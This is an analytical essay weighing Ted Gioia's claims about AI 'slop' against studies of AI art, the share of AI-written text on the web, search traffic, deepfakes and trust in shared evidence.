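The profit motive that Gioia blames for slop can also work against it, depending on what a company sells. Snap's decision to stop recommending slop suggests that it doesn't always pay better than serious work. Substack has a clearer reason to oppose slop, because it takes a cut of subscriptions and people subscribe to writers they trust. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Substack co-founder Chris Best warned that "Platforms that reward fakeness will create a race to the bottom".

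Some Substack writers were furious. 404 Media quotes Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, comparing the scan to a witch hunt. Pangram, which supplies the scan, estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, or around a hundred in a million. Monica Herbet, a Substack writer quoted by Press Gazette, objected that she uses AI but supplies the memories, arguments and final judgement herself, which even a perfectly accurate scan would not show.

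### Is AI art hollow?

Gioia thinks no rule or tool could fix AI art. He argues that AI has no self or subjective experience and knows objects only secondhand, through data, so whatever it makes "will inevitably feel empty and hollow". He treats two claims as one here, that nobody means anything by the work and that audiences will feel that absence. Researchers can test the second claim, and they often find that audiences don't feel it.

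In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, mixed with ChatGPT's imitations. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated the AI poems higher overall, though people gave a poem a lower score when told it came from AI. The readers were not experts, and they may have preferred the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to follow.

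In a 2025 study with tougher judges, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and several AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who did not know which passages were AI-written, strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions. This result counts against the idea that readers can sense a missing self, but it supports Gioia's claim that AI art depends on imitation, since the model needed an author's complete works to succeed. We can learn little from such short passages about whether AI can sustain a novel.

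A study in the January 2026 issue of the journal *Patterns* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Arend Hintze and colleagues had one AI system draw a picture from a sentence and another describe the picture, then fed the description back to the first and repeated the process for 100 rounds. Across 700 runs with varied starting prompts, the pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock subjects, such as lighthouses, cathedrals and city streets at night. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music". They used older models, and each translation between words and pictures loses detail, so some drift was likely. More importantly, nobody chose or rejected anything along the way, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues had an aim and selected the training material to suit it. The two results are compatible if good AI work depends heavily on what people ask for and keep.

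Blind tests can't settle Gioia's claim about meaning. Someone who discards two hundred AI pictures and keeps one can mean something by the choice, much as a photographer does. Jonathan Laramy, whose videos feature an AI presenter called Chloe, says he uses the technology to bring history to life, though Kapwing notes that viewers have criticized his channel's accuracy. But a reader who is moved by a poem and then learns that nobody wrote it from experience may reasonably feel cheated. The lower scores for labelled poems could reflect prejudice, or they could mean that people value poetry partly as contact with another person, so it would be a mistake to assume that the blind scores are the correct ones.

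### The case for slop

In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, the writer Deni Ellis Béchard uses history to defend slop. He argues that new media have always produced rubbish and that some of it led to art. Cheap printed ballads inspired Shakespeare and Coleridge. Samuel Johnson made his early living in Grub Street, the London district of hack writers in the 1700s, and B-movie studios trained Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese. Béchard admits that most AI output deserves to be called slop, and that it is now almost free to make but takes up other people's attention and creates doubt.

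Grub Street and the B-movie studios helped future artists by paying them to practise. A person who automates 60,000 songs or cat videos gets much less practice at writing music or directing actors, and Gioia doesn't discuss this weakness in his examples. The cycle could still repeat if AI lets people with little money make ambitious films, but then the art would come from those filmmakers, and the slop would contribute very little.

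Cody Kommers and colleagues defend slop in an academic paper, "Why Slop Matters" (2025). According to the summary in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich, 2026), they first argue that slop meets a demand, because people have odd, personal tastes that human creators cannot satisfy at scale. A child might love a video of their own father dancing in his underwear, and AI can make one without the father's cooperation. Kommers and colleagues add that critics once despised kitsch and later found value in it, so they may come to value slop too.

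Nishal and colleagues reply that the dancing father in Kommers and colleagues' paper doesn't fit that paper's own definition of slop. The paper defines slop as mass-producible content with little communicative intent, but the child wants one particular joke for one viewer. Nishal and colleagues also argue that platforms create much of the demand by designing their apps to keep people scrolling, and that kitsch recovered its reputation because people shared and discussed it over many years. Fan fiction has communities that do this, but a video made for one person probably never will.

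The point about the father is convincing. The argument about kitsch is less secure, because the lack of intent is part of the definition of slop and is then used to show that slop lacks what made kitsch valuable. In practice, slop may also have more of a social side than the argument allows. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop". Most of the themes they found were hostile, but some users were entertained. They joked about an "AI slop cinematic universe" and kept track of its recurring characters, which is at least the beginning of a shared culture.

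### Gioia's counterculture

Gioia's answer is to build alternatives. In a conversation with the host of his podcast on The Honest Broker, he says that four studios make most films, three companies control most hit songs and five publishers control 80% of books. These figures describe concentrated ownership, but they don't show that the films, songs or books have got worse. His own career is more persuasive. Publishers expected his first two books to sell 5,000 to 10,000 copies each, and the third sold hundreds of thousands. He says publishers now want sales of 50,000 to 100,000 from the start, so he would never have reached the third book.

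Some of his readers deny that culture is in decline. One argued in a comment on a 2026 essay on The Honest Broker that chart music had always been dull, that underground music was as exciting as in the late 1970s, and that more of it was available than ever. A reply that appears to be Gioia's conceded that innovative music is still out there, "just harder to find". If the work exists, the problem is whether people can find it and whether its makers can earn a living. Slop could plausibly make both worse by taking up space in feeds, but nobody has measured how many human artists it displaces.

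According to another reader's list of his conclusions in the same comments, Gioia expects artists to form a resistance movement and lasting work to come only from the independent world. In the podcast he calls for parallel institutions with their own prizes, publishers and record labels. He predicts that trusted influencers will grow into such institutions, perhaps in five years, and has told the YouTuber Rick Beato that he should become the next record label.

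Gioia recognizes that this counterculture depends on platforms that other people own. Investors own Substack, and he expects private equity firms to start buying up its newsletters. He calls staying there a gamble, but he owns his work and can leave. Leaving is easier for him than for Beato, because Substack writers can export their mailing lists, while YouTubers cannot take their subscribers with them. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, is one of the two companies that Gioia says control 60% of online advertising money. Bandcamp, another of his examples, lets bands sell music directly to fans. Epic Games bought it in 2022 and sold it in 2023 to Songtradr, which kept only about half the staff.

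## Search results, fake footage and trust in what is online

In February 2025 Gioia published "The World's Largest Search Engine Doesn't Want You to Search", subtitled "Why is Google abandoning its core mission?" Judging by readers' replies on The Honest Broker, he compared Google to a roach motel, a trap that insects enter and never leave. Some readers were angry about the AI answers at the top of Google's results, and one had found that adding a swear word to a query made the AI answers disappear.

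Google's 2026 redesign goes further by giving AI answers more prominence than the familiar blue links, according to Axios' *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026). Google Search traffic to publishers fell 34% in a year, according to Chartbeat figures in Slashdot's *Publishers Are Losing Google Traffic As AI Answers Replace Links*. Over two years, small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals and large ones 22%, so the loss falls hardest on the kind of independent outlet that Gioia hopes will rescue culture.

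These numbers fit the complaint that Google would rather keep people on its own site than send them elsewhere, but they don't show that searchers are worse off. Someone who wants to know a film's running time is better served by the answer than by ten links. The harm may come later, if publishers lose visitors and can no longer afford to write the pages that Google's answers depend on. Many publishers rely on advertising that needs visitors, as CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) explains.

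By June, Gioia saw worsening search engines as one symptom of a much larger failure. In *The Ten Warning Signs* (2025), he describes "The Collapse of the Knowledge System", meaning the experts and institutions people used to trust. He writes that at least 40% of published studies fail to replicate, that research funding is drying up, and that the public derides white-collar experts but still pays extra for a good plumber. He also says companies impose AI as the new expert and are unconcerned when it makes things up. He thinks ten such signs at once can't be a coincidence, and he expects a new system built on human values to replace the old one.

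The coincidence is less striking because Gioia chose the ten signs and left out anything that had improved. Several predate generative AI. The Theranos fraud came to light in 2015, and psychologists were already arguing about replication by then. Failed replications are also an odd sign of collapse, since scientists discovered them by checking each other's work.

One of Gioia's examples is itself false, which shows how little technology a falsehood needs. He cites Builder.ai, an AI company once valued at $1.5 billion that supposedly relied on 700 workers in India pretending to be chatbots. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former engineers at the company and reported later that month that the story was false.

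### How much of the web is AI-written?

The best recent estimate of how much AI writing is on the web comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained writing that AI had generated or edited. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol published an estimate in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The actual share is far lower, but since January 2025 it has grown by about eight percentage points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate.

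AI detectors both raise false alarms and miss AI text, and Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. They assumed that pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so a detector that flags one is almost certainly wrong. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages. In tests on text known to be AI-generated, it caught about 72.5% of the English samples. If *f* is the share of pages flagged, *a* the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of AI text caught, the true share *p* is roughly:

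*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

If a detector with those error rates flagged 25% of pages, the true share would be about 30%. The researchers' statistical model makes the same kind of correction, but it lets error rates vary with language, page length and type of site, and uses a second detector on English pages.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later was 32.8%. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters and adjusted for missed AI text, while Pew reported the raw share flagged and seems to have used a stricter cutoff. But a threefold difference between two studies using the same main detector and archive suggests that neither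 figure is very precise.

The share is higher among newer pages. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of pages carry a date, according to its methodology. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues also found a share of 35% among English-language websites newly published by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite put the share at about half among new articles and listicles, and found it had hardly moved since early 2025, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Even if the AI share of new pages stays level, its share of the whole web can keep rising as new pages are added to the old human-written ones.

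None of these studies measures slop. A dog-walking business that uses ChatGPT to tidy up its home page counts toward the 24%, even if the owner has checked every word.

### Do people see it?

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least central group of domains, which is mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most central group, a few hundred domains that include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Over the whole period, the most central group held about 4% of the pages, but someone following links at random would have landed there about 30% of the time.

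For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It classified 14% of the articles as AI-generated, and only 7% of those in first place. Because AI's share of new articles is much larger than 14%, Graphite concludes that AI content performs badly. The comparison is unfair because Google's results include many articles written before ChatGPT existed. The lower share in first place is better evidence, though older pages may also rank higher because they have had longer to attract links.

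*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any difference in rank on Bing between mostly AI-written sites, whose median position was 12, and the rest, whose median was 11. Of the 10,000 how-to searches run for the study in 2025, 43.8% returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top ten. If such sites were spread at random, they would need to fill only about 6% of the top-ten places to produce that figure. But the 43.8% is a minimum, because fewer than a third of the sites had enough usable text to classify.

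He and Govindan's findings about money fit Gioia's argument. In their broader sample from Common Crawl, 79.6% of the mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of the others. The AI-written sites were also less likely to ask readers to subscribe or donate. Eighteen of them, with over 290,000 posts in total, shared one account on Google's advertising service, AdSense. Each of the eighteen credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Google takes a cut of AdSense revenue, so it earns some money from slop like this, though 12.1% of the other sites also used AdSense, compared with 16.9% of the AI-written ones.

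The AI writing that people see most often may be the answers Google puts above its search results. Studies of web pages don't count these answers.

In Dolezal and colleagues' survey of Americans, 75.1% leaned towards agreeing that AI text means they now come across more false information online. However, the three shares reported for this question add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. When the researchers checked 33 monthly samples of websites, they found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements, though with so few samples they could easily have missed a modest effect. They did find that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to each other in content than human-written ones, on their measure, and had a far more cheerful tone. This is some of the first measured support for Gioia's claim that the web has been "flattened".

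### Twelve months to the end of shared reality

*Our Shared Reality Will Self-Destruct in the Next 12 Months*, published in The Honest Broker, is Gioia's most alarming forecast. He seems to have published it in autumn 2025, in which case the twelve months have passed.

He begins with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of Stalin's secret police. After Yezhov's execution, Soviet censors removed him from a photograph taken beside the Moscow Canal. Original prints survived, and people later used the picture to mock Stalin. Gioia doubts that anyone will catch today's forgers this way. Once AI fakes are indistinguishable from real recordings, he argues, a real video proves no more than a fake one and "all evidence is tainted". Two football fans can argue over a referee's decision because both accept that there is a game. Gioia thinks people will lose this basic agreement and argue about whether events happened,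 not just what they meant.

He predicts six kinds of behaviour in everybody, including people who would otherwise be well integrated into their communities:

- **Skepticism:** they give credence to nothing, because they can't validate events.
- **Aloofness:** they have no shared basis for acting together.
- **Silence:** they stop talking, because discussion resolves nothing.
- **Indifference:** they lose interest in people and events.
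- **Distrust:** no expert or institution can fully earn their trust.
- **Hostility:** small provocations lead to conflict and violence.

Perfect fakes don't make all evidence worthless, though. False sentences have always looked like true ones, so people ask who wrote them and whether anyone else confirms them. They can do the same with video. Historians can show that the Yezhov photograph is a forgery, however good the retouching, because they have the original, and thousands of witnesses could contradict a fake video of a football match.

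Gioia's claim that people can't spot fakes was nearly true before he wrote the essay. In a Microsoft study published in May 2025, over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of real and AI-generated images and were right 62% of the time. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers by Alexander Diel and colleagues put average accuracy across images, video, audio and text at 55.5%, not significantly better than guessing. Generators have improved since, and listeners do no better with AI music. But people were already this bad at spotting fakes when Gioia predicted that shared reality had another year left, which suggests that this failure alone is not enough to destroy it.

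Paid software can still identify AI text. In a test by He and Govindan, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of which were AI-written. The free detector they used for their main study missed all 67 sites they made with an updated AI website builder in September 2026.

Trust in news was falling long before Gioia's forecast. Gallup found in September 2025 that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, down from 45% in 2018. Trust had also been as low as 32% in 2016, years before ChatGPT. Since 2018 it has fallen by an average of more than two points a year, so another drop of two or three points in 2026 would only continue the trend, while Gioia's forecast requires a much steeper drop.

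People sometimes dismiss real footage as fake. In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI, although his own press team had already confirmed it was real. Researchers call the advantage liars gain from such doubts the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal fake won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was a video. The experiments predate convincing AI video, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss.

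Gioia kept relying on shared evidence during the twelve months his forecast covered. In March 2026 he used the pianist Benny Green's public appeal to expose a counterfeit jazz record, and in July he based an essay on Netflix's published results. He expected readers to accept both. His forecast has failed as he worded it, though trust could still erode more slowly.

### Who would guard the record?

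Gioia's proposed remedies include records that nobody can alter, such as printed books, the Internet Archive and perhaps something like a blockchain. He also wants procedures modelled on the police chain of custody, which documents everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. He imagines "custodians of reality", high-powered notaries who would confirm that events took place and that recordings are genuine.

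These remedies can protect an existing record, but they can't guarantee that it was true to begin with. The Chicago Sun-Times printed its list of nonexistent books on paper, which preserved the error. A blockchain can show that a video hasn't changed since it was registered, but not that the footage was real. Dolezal and colleagues suggest signing material cryptographically at its source, which protects it from an earlier point, but people still have to trust whoever signs it.

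Custodians would also have to settle authorship disputes, where the evidence can be weak. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. According to Visokay and colleagues, the author denies using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when they wrote.

### Slop without deception, and deception without slop

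In *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, a report on a meeting of 20 experts at Columbia University in March 2026, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) are confident that AI has cut the cost of producing content to almost nothing and that spammers use it to attract audiences. They are much less sure about the effects. They say that trust in online content "may gradually erode" and that people may spend more time checking information, but that such harms are hard to measure because they build up slowly and have no single victim. Slop is also difficult to identify. They cite research by Chantal Shaib and others in which automated tools failed to reproduce professional editors' judgements of what counted as slop.

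The experts also tried to separate slop from deception, placing low-quality, mass-produced material between harmless creative uses and content meant to hurt or defraud others. Alexios Mantzarlis of the online publication The Indicator distinguishes "expressive" slop, which most viewers know is artificial, from "deceptive" slop, which can fool someone scrolling quickly. The openly absurd pictures that Gioia mocks are expressive, as are the AI videos of Jesus punching Donald Trump that Iranian diplomatic accounts posted in 2026. Those videos were propaganda, but they were hardly meant to be taken as real.

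Convincing fakes can also be used honestly. After Turkish authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in March 2025, his party used AI to generate a speech in his voice and played it to thousands of demonstrators. They were protesting his imprisonment, so few can have thought he was speaking live.

Gioia's argument about slop therefore applies only to some deception, such as the scam Pages on Facebook, where low production costs let the fraudster try thousands of times and the platform may profit from the attention. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to ruin a politician with one forged video, because the forger needs quality more than quantity and may not care about advertising money, and the platform has little to gain from showing the video. If every feed stopped carrying slop, that video would be just as easy to make and might be easier to believe, because viewers would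 have fewer reasons to be suspicious.
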